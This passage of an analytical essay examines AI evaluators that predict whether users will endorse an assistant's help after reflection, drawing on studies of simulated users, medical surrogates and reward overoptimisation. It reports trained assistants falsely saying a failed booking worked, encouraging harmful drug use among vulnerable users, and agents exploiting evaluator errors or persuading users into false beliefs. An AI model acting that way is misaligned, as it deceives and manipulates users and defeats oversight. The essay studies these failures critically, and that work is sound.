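Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test, in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. Each person read three Reddit comments on a topic and then gave their view again. Six models received the person's demographic details, personality scores, original view and the same comments, and predicted the new view on a five-point scale.

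Five of the six models showed no significant overall bias towards one side, but their predictions for individuals were still off by 0.64 to 0.82 of a point on average. The biased model's were off by 0.90. The models also predicted too many changes of view, since real participants mostly kept theirs, and participants who did change tended to move further than the models predicted. The models' rankings of how convincing each person would find the three comments had practically no relation to the person's own rankings.

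All six models failed when they also had to guess the person's original view, and demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. This is partly good news for an evaluator, since an assistant often knows the user's first reaction. But when most people don't change their minds, their first answer largely predicts their final one. An error of 0.64 is therefore impressive only if it is lower than the error from copying the first answer, which would miss every change of mind the evaluator is meant to predict.

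In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) used 12 models to simulate 341 participants in an experiment where people rated political statements, saw other people's ratings and could revise their own. Here too, the models generally revised more than the participants had. Eleven of them followed other people's ratings more closely than the participants did, and the simulated changes correlated only weakly with the real ones at the individual level. A simulated user who reflects by talking to a friend would probably agree with the friend too readily.

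Users of Reddit's ChangeMyView forum post an opinion and publicly mark replies that change their mind. For *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had persuaded the original poster and one that hadn't. Eight models judged the replies one at a time and were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The posters may not have read some of the "unpersuasive" replies, so the models' true performance could be somewhat better. People were more open to replies that introduced new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. This suggests that models may be poor at predicting reflection, which often depends on a consideration the person hadn't thought of.

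Every model was harder to persuade when Chen and colleagues asked it to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer than when they asked it to play the poster. A developer could therefore raise or lower the predicted rate of regret by switching between "you are this user" and "predict what this user would think".

### Simulated deliberation

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) compares models with people who deliberated at America in One Room, a 2019 event in which 526 registered voters read balanced briefing materials and discussed five areas of policy. Afterwards the voters were slightly less hostile to the other party. The models answered as each participant, based on 13 demographic facts about that person, before and after a briefing. The table gives the average change in hostility on a scale from 0 to 10.

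| | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

One model moved in the opposite direction from the people, one hardly moved, and the other three moved five to seven times as far as the people did. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the people had talked to one another and the models had only read a policy briefing. All five models are also fairly old now. But these limitations don't easily explain the result of one control, in which Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Both models they tested this way, GPT-5.1 and Gemini, became less hostile by 0.75, more than three times the effect of the real event on voters. Anyone who simulates reflection should run the same check, because a predicted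 change of mind is weak evidence of what reflection would do if unrelated articles also produce one.

Newer models had similar trouble with the reactor poll. After three days of deliberation, the real panel's support for resuming construction was almost unchanged, at 59.2%, but all six of Jang and colleagues' simulated panels ended with a majority for stopping. The simulated discussion seems to have had little effect. When the researchers kept the simulated participants from seeing what the others wrote, the panels' final results were within 9 points of those they reached after debating.

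Reminding the models of a position did affect them. In Jang and colleagues' other debates, about half of the simulated participants switched sides when the prompt didn't state their starting position, and far fewer did when it restated that position in one line. In the reactor poll, 81% to 93% switched when the prompt presented an opposing argument as something they had said themselves. Pohl and colleagues found that the model needs the person's real starting view, but Jang and colleagues' results suggest that an evaluator that includes this view in the prompt may get it repeated back. If the prompt in the sibling case mentions that the user approved the draft, the model may predict continued approval for that reason alone.

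In a simulated conversation, the same model usually plays both the user and the friend, so the two are likely to notice and miss the same things. In Flechtner (2026), *The Deliberative Deficit*, groups of five simulated participants discussed topics from real citizens' assemblies. Their discussions were as respectful and well reasoned as people's, but they started with only about a third of the diversity of human views. Their views then moved further apart, whereas people's views usually move closer together. A transcript of a simulated conversation can therefore be convincing and still be a poor forecast of what the user would endorse on reflection.

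### Predicting what a patient would choose

Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades. When a patient is unconscious or otherwise unable to decide, doctors often turn to a surrogate, usually a relative. Under the standard of substituted judgment, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a counterfactual question (what would the patient decide in these circumstances if they could?) and a normative claim (that the right decision is the one that matches the answer). AI evaluators that predict reflective judgments depend on the same two parts, and better predictions help only with the counterfactual question.

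David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' treatment preferences. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that the studies asked patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations and asked their surrogates to predict the answers. The review covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't significantly improve accuracy.

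Results from individual studies vary more. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists one study in which accuracy ranged from 17% to 97% depending on the scenario, and another in which prior discussion did correlate with better predictions.

High agreement can also hide a failure to know the patient. In a study of imaginary strokes, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates correctly predicted 96% of the time whether patients would accept a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, and surrogates identified only one of the five who didn't. A statistic called kappa corrects for this, giving 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

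kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is about 0.951, so kappa is (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. Surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time across the study's four scenarios, but kappa was never higher than about 0.18 in any of them. Chen and colleagues' models had kappas between 0.08 and 0.18.

*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that some of surrogates' errors in predicting what patients would want come from differences in how much risk the surrogate and the patient would accept. Some surrogates also aren't trying to predict. In one study, 78% of surrogates said they focused more on the patient's wellbeing than on the patient's preferences.

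In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model to help make treatment decisions for incapacitated patients. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the plan. Researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, values and treatment preferences, and the model would use the answers of similar people to estimate what a patient would want. One objection is that this estimate reflects the preferences of similar people rather than the patient's own. A man who has always dreaded aggressive treatment may belong to a group that mostly wants it. Respecting his autonomy seems to require basing the decision on his own values.

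Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded by proposing a personalised version, a language model trained on material from the patient's own life, such as social media posts. This answers the objection in principle, because the prediction would then depend on what this patient said and did. The results from Park and colleagues offer indirect support for this approach, since personal material clearly improved predictions of attitudes. But it didn't improve predictions of choices with money at stake, and treatment choices also have high stakes. A direct test is difficult because the predictor is meant for unconscious patients, who can't say whether its prediction was right.

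*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the personalised version as well, on the grounds that a predictor is unnecessary if the patient wrote down what they wanted, and its output is a guess if they didn't. This argument leaves out the many patients whose writings bear on the decision without settling it. Most people never write an advance directive, and according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, existing ones often don't cover the situation that arises. But someone who never mentioned ventilators may have written a lot about dependence, pain and religion, which is evidence about what they would want.

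Defenders also reply that substituted judgment respects the autonomy the patient used to have. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that there is often no medically superior option, so the decision depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. Somebody has to estimate this, and relatives do it badly and under great stress. This reply is strong when the alternative is another person's guess, but it gives much less support to a predictor that overrules the family. Families seem to agree. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed liked the idea of a predictor, but they wanted surrogates to decide how to use it, and some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care.

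The argument is even weaker for chatbots than for hospitals. Doctors need a prediction because the patient can't answer, but an assistant can ask the user who is about to send the angry message.

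## What optimising the prediction does to the evaluator and the user

Researchers picked the questions in advance when they tested simulated users. Accurate prediction is harder once an evaluator is in use, because the assistant selects its answers, or learns to write them, according to the evaluator's scores. This favours answers that the evaluator overrates. It also rewards the assistant for changing what the user will later endorse, and making the evaluator more accurate doesn't remove that incentive.

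### Why the winning draft is overrated

Suppose the assistant writes 100 drafts of the message to the sibling and shows the user the one with the highest score. For each draft,

score = true value + error

where the true value is how the user would rate the draft after a calm week. Assume that true values and errors are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The best of 100 drafts then scores about 3.5 on average, but its true value averages only about 1.8. The errors average zero across all the drafts, but about 1.8 for the winner.

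This happens because half of the variance in the scores comes from error, so the best estimate of a draft's true value is half its score:

E[true value | score] = score × 1 / (1 + 1)

A perfect evaluator would have found a draft worth 2.5. With normal distributions, the average true value of the highest-scoring of 100 drafts is 2.5 multiplied by the correlation between score and true value, and that correlation is 0.71 here. Peng and colleagues' digital twins had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the people they imitated. If an evaluator's scores were no better correlated with the true values of drafts, the draft it chose would be worth about 0.5. A perfect evaluator could do slightly better with only two drafts to choose from.

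In this example, searching more widely still helps. The best of 10,000 drafts has an average true value of 2.7, although its score is 5.4. Rare but large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the evaluator is exactly right about most drafts but overrates one in a thousand by 10 points, perhaps because of a flattering phrase. The top-scoring draft then has an average true value of 1.5 with 10 drafts, 2.3 with 100 and 1.4 with 1,000, because 1,000 drafts will probably include an overrated one.

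Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found this kind of rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. They then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they chose the best of n answers, the large model's score roughly followed

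d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger reward models and more training data allowed more improvement, but in reinforcement learning a penalty for drift did no better than stopping early.

More recent results are mixed. A 2025 programming experiment by Farquhar and colleagues produced a similar gap between measured reward and real performance. But when Sharma and colleagues gave a preference model more candidate replies to choose from in 2026, its preference for distorting replies hardly grew. The amount of damage selection does therefore depends on whether the evaluator's errors favour a recognisable kind of answer.

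A developer can reduce the damage by discounting uncertain scores. Suppose an ordinary draft scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25, and a strange one scores 4 with an error variance of 4. Their expected true values are 2/1.25 = 1.6 and 4/5 = 0.8, so the ordinary draft is the better choice. Developers can estimate uncertainty from disagreement between several evaluators, but evaluators trained on the same labels may all make the same mistake.

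### Should an agent aim for a high score?

Ranking 100 drafts is a limited search. A capable agent whose goal is a high score could search much more widely and deliberately look for answers that fool the evaluator. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard* argues against building such agents. In its example, an agent cares only about how many diamonds a very smart person thinks a plan will produce. The agent then has a reason to choose a plan that misleads that person into giving a higher number, even if the plan produces fewer diamonds.

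In the sibling case, one assistant might aim to write a message that the user will stand by, while another might aim for the highest possible predicted verdict. If both discover that the evaluator overrates any draft containing the word "boundaries", only the second will exploit this by adding the word and looking for others like it. The developer then has to defend the evaluator against the assistant that the evaluator is supposed to guide.

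The objection also applies to Christiano's Arthur, unless he has very few actions to choose from. If Arthur can only press one of ten buttons, Hugh might judge each option correctly, but if Arthur can write any three-paragraph message, some of the possible messages would probably fool Hugh.

The objection doesn't apply to every use of an evaluator in training. Rewarding a model for good answers changes how it behaves but doesn't necessarily make it seek rewards. *Inner and outer alignment* suggests that a developer could plausibly train a well-behaved agent without an evaluator that is robust against every possible plan.

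Critics reply that giving an agent the right goal directly is no easier. A mother who tries to teach her child to value hard work might raise one who values difficulty instead, and who takes harder and harder courses and gets worse grades. A developer who mistakenly rewards pictures of diamonds might likewise train an agent to pursue pictures instead of diamonds. Both the child and the agent would pursue the wrong goal competently, without trying to fool an evaluator.

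Critics also argue that the evaluator only has to be good enough that this particular agent can't exploit its errors, and that it could inspect the agent's reasoning as well as the finished plan. Considering only three plans isn't safe in itself, because something had to select those three from all the possible plans.

As the critics say, both designs can fail, and the thought experiments behind the argument can't show which would fail more often. But an agent that cares about the message itself has no motive to look for the evaluator's mistakes. Developers who can't reliably produce such an agent can still limit how hard the system searches for high-scoring messages, for example by ranking a few ordinary drafts instead of giving a planner the score as its goal.

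### A correct prediction that rewards persuasion

Suppose that over several weeks the assistant suggests that the sibling is turning their mother against the user to inherit her house. The user comes to believe this false claim and sends the angry message. After a calm week, the user endorses the message and thanks the assistant for explaining what was going on. An evaluator that predicted the user would endorse the message made a correct prediction.

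If 60% of users would endorse the assistant's help after an accurate conversation and 95% after a persuasive one like this, a perfect evaluator of later endorsement would score the persuasive conversation higher. Waiting longer to ask users wouldn't help unless they learned that the theory was false. Persuasion may also make users easier to predict, since they interpret everything the sibling does in the same way.

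Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a formal model of this problem. The usual model of a decision-making agent is a Markov decision process: the agent takes an action a in state s, the world moves to a new state s′, and a fixed function R gives the reward. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes their beliefs, emotions and preferences. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), and the world and the person change together according to

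T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

In one example, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently wants the system never to show him any, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he became one, he would want the system to always show them. Bob rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later exposure +100. Three exposures therefore add up to 100, so a system that maximises the total rating turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

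Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. By their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it makes the person's cognitive state develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
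| Final reward | The person's at the end, about everything that happened | Gives earlier objections no weight |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can stop the person from changing their mind, or lead them into a life they will hate |
| Natural shifts | The person's as they would have developed without the system | Gives no credit for improving on that development, and can still reward bad influence |
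| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter their development | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's about the next step only | Still rewards clickbait |
| Privileged reward | That of one cognitive state the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and the system may still push the person away from it |
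| ParetoUD | All the selves the person could become, each of which must do at least as well as under inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

Training an assistant to maximise an evaluator's prediction of the user's verdict after a week comes closest to optimising final reward. Under final reward, the system manipulates Bob even when it plans only one step ahead, because the objective uses Bob's views after the manipulation and ignores his original ones. Carroll and colleagues think that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles this objective too, since raters judge answers after reading them.

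Using the person's initial judgment doesn't reliably prevent the system from influencing them either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. A system that maximises his initial preferences encourages him to become one, and continues to do so after he comes to dislike the life, because the earlier Derek would have approved.

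Carroll and colleagues chose these tiny examples to show that each objective can fail, not how often it would. The difficulty remains even though the examples assume that the system knows everybody's preferences and how they change. Good teachers also give people new preferences, and the mathematics can't show which influence is bad. With a different story attached to Bob's numbers, the same influence can look desirable.

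### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training produces such behaviour in language models. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, to produce more replies of the kind simulated users liked and fewer of the kind they disliked.

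In one setting, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the assistant learned to encourage them. In another, the assistant tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool failed. Because the user couldn't see the error, the assistant learned to say that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip.

A third setting is closer to the case of the persuaded user. Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated later replies more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the risks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit the set-up is unrealistic, but it shows a model learning to change a user's behaviour because doing so leads to higher ratings.

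In a later version of the drug-use setting, only 2% of users were vulnerable, and these were described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The assistant learned to encourage harm among these users and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. In a product with a million users, this would harm 20,000 people while barely affecting average scores. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the trained model's results looked no different from the original's.

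Obvious remedies worked only partly. The harmful behaviour largely persisted even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about the booking and instead tried more subtly to put the user off travelling. When a trained model could write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user. This reasoning may not show how the model reached its reply, but it is a reason not to treat an assistant's stated concern for the user as evidence that it is helping.

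Williams and colleagues found the same pattern with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Their simulated users gave immediate feedback, so the experiment doesn't test an evaluator trained on reflective judgments. Such an evaluator would probably penalise the booking lie, since travellers eventually find out they have no ticket. It might miss the harm to a person who still believes a month later that the drug is helping them.

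Later evidence is less direct. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports misalignment in language models that compete for audiences, which gives them a related incentive, but it does not repeat the same experiment. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which real people judged answers and training seemed to teach models to mislead them. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* disputes that finding and reports that it did not hold once problems in the set-up were fixed, though it acknowledges that this evidence is not comprehensive. It also stresses that feedback from paid raters differs from feedback from users. The assistant usually has no information about a rater but may have a lot about a user.

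*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how conversations with a model about public policy, finance and health affect real people in the US, the UK and India. It measures how often the model uses manipulative techniques separately from how much it changes people's beliefs and decisions, including some decisions with real stakes. A developer needs both measurements because a model that rarely manipulates may be very effective when it does, and the people it persuades may give it excellent ratings.

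### "Constructive Alignment" and the persuaded user

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so designers should set limits on that influence. Their system tries to improve its estimate of the person's wellbeing, subject to five constraints. One of them, reflective endorsement, limits later dissatisfaction:

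D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, and D_refl is how strongly the person, judging by those preferences, would rather have had some readily available alternative. The designer allows dissatisfaction up to ε.

The persuaded user easily passes this test. They are glad they sent the message and grateful to the assistant, by their final preferences, so D_refl is close to zero. A user who got an accurate answer and still feels torn about the quarrel might fail. A constraint doesn't reward the assistant for reducing dissatisfaction below ε, but persuasion can still be an easy way to meet it.

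Two of the other constraints don't help much here. Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values, but the false theory may reduce that conflict, because the user no longer feels torn between anger and affection. Empowerment favours keeping options open when the system is unsure what the person wants, so it has little effect when a persuaded user seems very sure.

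Bounded influence is more promising. It limits how far and how fast a person's preferences may move away from where they would be under a baseline policy, such as one with minimal intervention. Kanwal and Tran measure this as the distance between two averages:

Δ(t) = distance(E[θ_t | policy], E[θ_t | baseline])

If a developer estimates the averages across all users, they can hide large changes in individuals. Suppose hostility towards a sibling is scored from 0 to 1 and would average 0.5 without the assistant. If the assistant moves half of its users to 0.9 and half to 0.1, the average stays at 0.5 and Δ is zero. If it raises hostility by 0.5 in 2% of users, the average rises by just 0.01. The constraint would need to apply to individuals or small groups to catch the targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

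Epistemic integrity is the constraint that directly forbids this persuasion. It requires that the expected error in the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences not increase. The assistant would violate it if the user started with no firm view about the house and ended up believing there was a plot. But applying the constraint requires knowing that there was no plot, and the assistant has heard only the user's account. The constraint also doesn't cover moral disagreement, so it wouldn't stop the assistant from convincing the user that a decent sibling would have given up the night shifts.

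The proposal does better than a rule based on final preferences alone, but nearly all the protection comes from the constraints on influence and false beliefs. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the measures, limits or baseline, and they haven't tested the framework on a system. They also concede that limiting preference change is a poor rule for someone whose preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination.

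### Keeping persuasion out of the score

If the evaluator judged the conversation by the user's earlier preferences, a user who had been persuaded by the assistant couldn't approve it retrospectively. A developer could ask the user beforehand what kinds of help they would accept, or train the evaluator on the views they held before the quarrel. This works well against a sudden change of view, but it handles legitimate learning badly. If the assistant correctly explains that the care home can't treat the mother's condition, the user ought to reconsider, yet an evaluator based on their old views might penalise the conversation. The earlier preferences may also have been formed in the first minute of anger, or in previous conversations with the same assistant.

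A second option is to predict how the user would judge the conversation after a calm week in which the assistant had not influenced them. To score a claim about a plot, the evaluator would predict how the user would judge it if they heard about the conversation from outside, with access to the mother and the sibling but without weeks of the assistant's suggestions. Christiano's agent similarly considers what a person would have thought of an attempt at persuasion before it happened. Developers could collect labels for this by randomly assigning some willing users to discuss a problem with a friend instead of the assistant, then asking them to judge the assistant's proposed advice.

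This prediction is hard to define for someone who consults an assistant about everything, because the assistant has influenced every recent version of them. Removing all of the assistant's influence would also remove its correct explanation of the care-home contract. A better rule might let the imagined user see the assistant's factual claims and independent evidence about them, but remove its repetition, flattery and choice of emphasis. Emphasis and information won't always be easy to separate, and Derek could have endorsed becoming a poet even without an AI's influence.

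The developer can also give the user some control over the reflection procedure by having the assistant ask questions such as "Do you want me to tell you when I think you may regret something?" The answer is most useful if it comes before the assistant has changed the user's views, because a persuaded user will probably tell the assistant to continue as it has. Asking also influences people, and an assistant that asks too often will teach them to answer without thinking.

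For a personal assistant, these methods probably work best together. The evaluator can give credit for changing a user's mind when the user accepted that kind of help beforehand, independent evidence supports the factual claims, and the user still endorses the change later. If any of these conditions fails, the developer shouldn't train the assistant to produce the change. This rule is cautious in the same way as ParetoUD and will sometimes withhold credit for good advice, but the assistant can still answer questions without being rewarded for persuasion.

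### When the prediction conflicts with the request

Suppose the evaluator predicts that the user will regret the message, but the user has read the assistant's objections and still wants it. Refusing for the user's own good would be paternalism, but refusing because the message threatens the sibling would not be, and the case for refusing on that ground doesn't depend on what the user will later endorse.

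The case for overriding a request is strongest when the person asked in advance for it to be overridden. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Refusing could respect Alice's attempt to control a temptation she had foreseen. But she may have recovered, or learned that the medical advice was wrong. The assistant can't assume that her earlier instruction has more authority just because it sounded more sensible.

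Without such an arrangement, an override depends on the prediction, which will often be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users would regret their messages, and the evaluator flags 80 of those messages and 90 of the 900 that users would stand by. An assistant that refused all 170 flagged requests would be wrong more often than right, even though the evaluator flagged most of the messages users would regret.

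Refusing also makes these mistakes hard to discover. If the assistant never writes the message, nobody learns how the user would have judged it after sending it. The user may later endorse the refusal because the quarrel faded, but that doesn't show that sending the message would have been worse. An evaluator trained on such cases could become more confident without becoming more accurate.

A warning is justified at much lower accuracy, because a user who was right loses only a few seconds. The assistant can offer a version without the two sentences about the sibling's marriage and present its prediction as a guess. It should stop warning once the user has understood and decided, because repeating a warning until someone gives in is a way of overriding them. OpenAI's rule that a predicted decision is not a decision already made supports this approach.

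The assistant should sometimes defer to the user, such as when the stakes are low, when the evaluator is unsure, or when the user has said that they regret staying silent more than they regret their outbursts. If it defers, some users will send messages that damage their families, and some will be too angry to listen to a warning. The assistant can offer users who want more protection an arrangement that they control. For example, when Alice first asks for help, she could decide that cancelling her food rule will take 24 hours, after which the assistant must accept the cancellation.

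## Testing predictions when reflective judgments are rarely observed

A warning about the two sentences is worth giving only if the evaluator behind it does better than guessing. To check this, a developer needs reflective judgments to compare with the predictions, but very few users ever give one. The evaluator can also fail in several ways. It may not predict what users say after a calm week. It may predict this well when the developer wanted to know something else. Or it may do well on last month's conversations but badly on the answers an assistant writes after being trained against it.

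### An audit with random follow-up

Suppose the evaluator predicts whether users will endorse the assistant's help after a calm week. An audit could go like this:

1. The developer picks 1,000 conversations at random and stores the evaluator's prediction for each one before contacting anybody.
2. Seven days after each conversation, the developer invites the user to look at it again.
3. The user rereads the original text, including who suggested what, and any document it was about, such as the care-home contract.
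4. If the user is still angry or upset, they postpone the session to another day.
5. The user answers two questions: whether they would still want to have sent the message, and whether the assistant handled the request well.

Storing the predictions first prevents the developer from adjusting the evaluator to fit the answers. Random selection matters because users who return unprompted to complain or say thank you are unusual. The invitation comes a week after the original conversation so that expecting a test doesn't change how users behave in it.

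A random sample may contain too few of the conversations that matter. If 2% of conversations involve messages to relatives, a sample of 1,000 will include only about 20 of them. The developer can instead draw 300 from that group and 700 from the rest, then weight each group by its actual share of conversations. Each conversation in the first group would count as 1/15 of a conversation, and each of the others as 1.4.

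### Accuracy on changed judgments

In the Ought and Oxford dataset, people's slow judgments mostly stayed close to their quick ones, and users probably don't change their minds about most chatbot answers either. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 judgments in the audit stay the same after reflection and 100 change. The table compares an evaluator with a rule that copies each user's immediate approval or disapproval.

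| | Right about unchanged judgments | Right about changed judgments | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the immediate judgment | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% |
| Evaluator | 820 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 88% |

Copying users' first answers has the higher overall accuracy, but it gives the developer no new information because the developer already has those answers. Of the 140 users the evaluator predicts will change their minds, 60 (43%) do, compared with 40 (5%) of the other 860.

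Whether the evaluator is better in practice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Copying misses 100 changes, while the evaluator misses 40 and raises 80 false alarms. The evaluator therefore does less harm if missing a change is more than a third worse than a false alarm. That seems likely if the evaluator only triggers warnings, but not if it triggers refusals.

Measuring accuracy on changed judgments also requires a large audit. If the evaluator predicts 60 out of 100 changed judgments correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 69%. An audit of 200 replies would contain about 20 changes, and 12 correct predictions out of 20 give an interval from 39% to 78%. The developer should also report accuracy separately for each direction of change. If 90 of the 100 changes are from approval to regret, an evaluator that tends to predict regret will get many of them right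 but miss the users who came to appreciate an answer they had disliked.

### A baseline with no user profile

An evaluator can also seem to know a user when it only knows what people generally like. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how far that general knowledge goes, using 2,830 questions, each from a different user and with a list of things that user needed the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered the list and another that avoided it. Human annotators rated both kinds of answer as accurate and relevant, but for meeting the user's own needs, they gave the first kind an average of between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

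The reward models then had to pick the answer that suited the user. The best score in any subject area was 75.94%, and the model that reached it had no information about the user. When the same model had the user's list of needs, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%. Ma and colleagues attribute the high score without a profile to the overlap between personal needs and ordinary good advice. For example, one user needed help communicating with a supervisor, and a model can prefer an answer that encourages talking to the supervisor without knowing who asked.

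General reward models became less accurate on average when the prompt included up to ten of the user's past questions. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the original level, when another model first turned those questions into a profile listing the user's likely needs. Among reward models fine-tuned for personalisation, profiles helped in 12 of 15 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but had mixed effects with a smaller one. A user's history evidently contains useful information, but an evaluator given that history may not use it well.

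The percentages don't apply to reflective judgments, because the researchers built the pairs from users' stated needs and nobody reconsidered anything. A developer can still use the baseline by running the same evaluator without a profile, with the right profile, and with another user's profile. If the evaluator predicts verdicts in the sibling case as well with a stranger's chat history as with the user's own, it has learned how people in general regret angry messages, and the developer has no grounds for calling its predictions personal.

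### When four in five users don't reply

So far every user in the audit has answered, which is unrealistic. Suppose only 20% reply, and 70% of those endorse the assistant's help. The true rate of endorsement among all the users invited then lies between these limits:

lowest possible rate = 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14

highest possible rate = 0.14 + 0.8 = 0.94

The endorsement rate among invited users is 14% if everyone who ignored the invitation would regret the help, and 94% if they would all endorse it. Inviting a million users instead of a thousand doesn't narrow this range, because its width is the share who don't reply, which is 80% here.

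Neither extreme is likely, and a developer can narrow the range by assuming, for example, that between 50% and 80% of the silent users would endorse the help. The overall rate is then between 54% and 78%. But users may ignore an email from the company because they regret the help, so the developer needs some evidence that at least half of the silent users would endorse it.

A developer can choose 100 silent users at random and pay them well to answer. If 80 answer and half of those endorse the help, then, leaving aside sampling error, the rate among silent users is between 40% and 60%, and the overall rate is between 46% and 62%. These 100 expensive follow-ups narrow the overall range from 80 percentage points to 16, so a developer with a fixed budget will often learn more by pursuing a few people persistently than by emailing many more once.

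### Verdicts that vary from day to day

Users who do reply may give a different answer on another day. A developer can measure this by taking the same people through the same procedure twice, far enough apart that they don't just repeat what they remember. The correlation between the two sets of verdicts estimates their reliability, which is the share of the variation in verdicts that is stable. Reliability limits how well any evaluator can do:

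highest possible correlation = √reliability = √0.64 = 0.8

An evaluator that correlates at 0.6 with such verdicts therefore correlates at 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 with their stable part. This calculation assumes that the evaluator can't predict the noise. If people judge more harshly late at night and the evaluator knows when they will answer, it can predict part of what the calculation counts as noise. Low reliability may also mean that people really changed their minds between the sessions.

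Language models used as evaluators are also noisy. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that AI judges have low reliability when they repeat the same rating. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), which collected ten ratings of each response, reports that at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common score. If an evaluator's reliability is 0.81 and the verdicts' reliability is 0.64, the highest possible correlation between the two falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Averaging several runs easily reduces the evaluator's noise, but users can't repeat their calm week of reflection, so the noise in their verdicts can't be reduced the same way.

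Noise does the most harm to measured accuracy on changed judgments. Suppose 6% of users change their minds, and 5% of recorded verdicts are wrong at random, for instance because someone pressed the wrong button. Real changes that are recorded correctly make up 0.06 × 0.95 = 5.7% of the audit, and false changes make up 0.94 × 0.05 = 4.7%. Nearly half of the apparent changes are therefore errors, and even an evaluator that predicted every user's true verdict would match only about 55% of them. Before concluding that the evaluator is inaccurate, the developer should ask some of the people who seemed to change their minds, and some who didn't, to confirm their answers.

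### Correcting an average prediction

The evaluator can score every conversation, but its average may be wrong. An audit with full replies is right on average, but it is small. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. In the form given by *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the estimate is

mean prediction overall − (mean prediction in the audit − observed rate in the audit)

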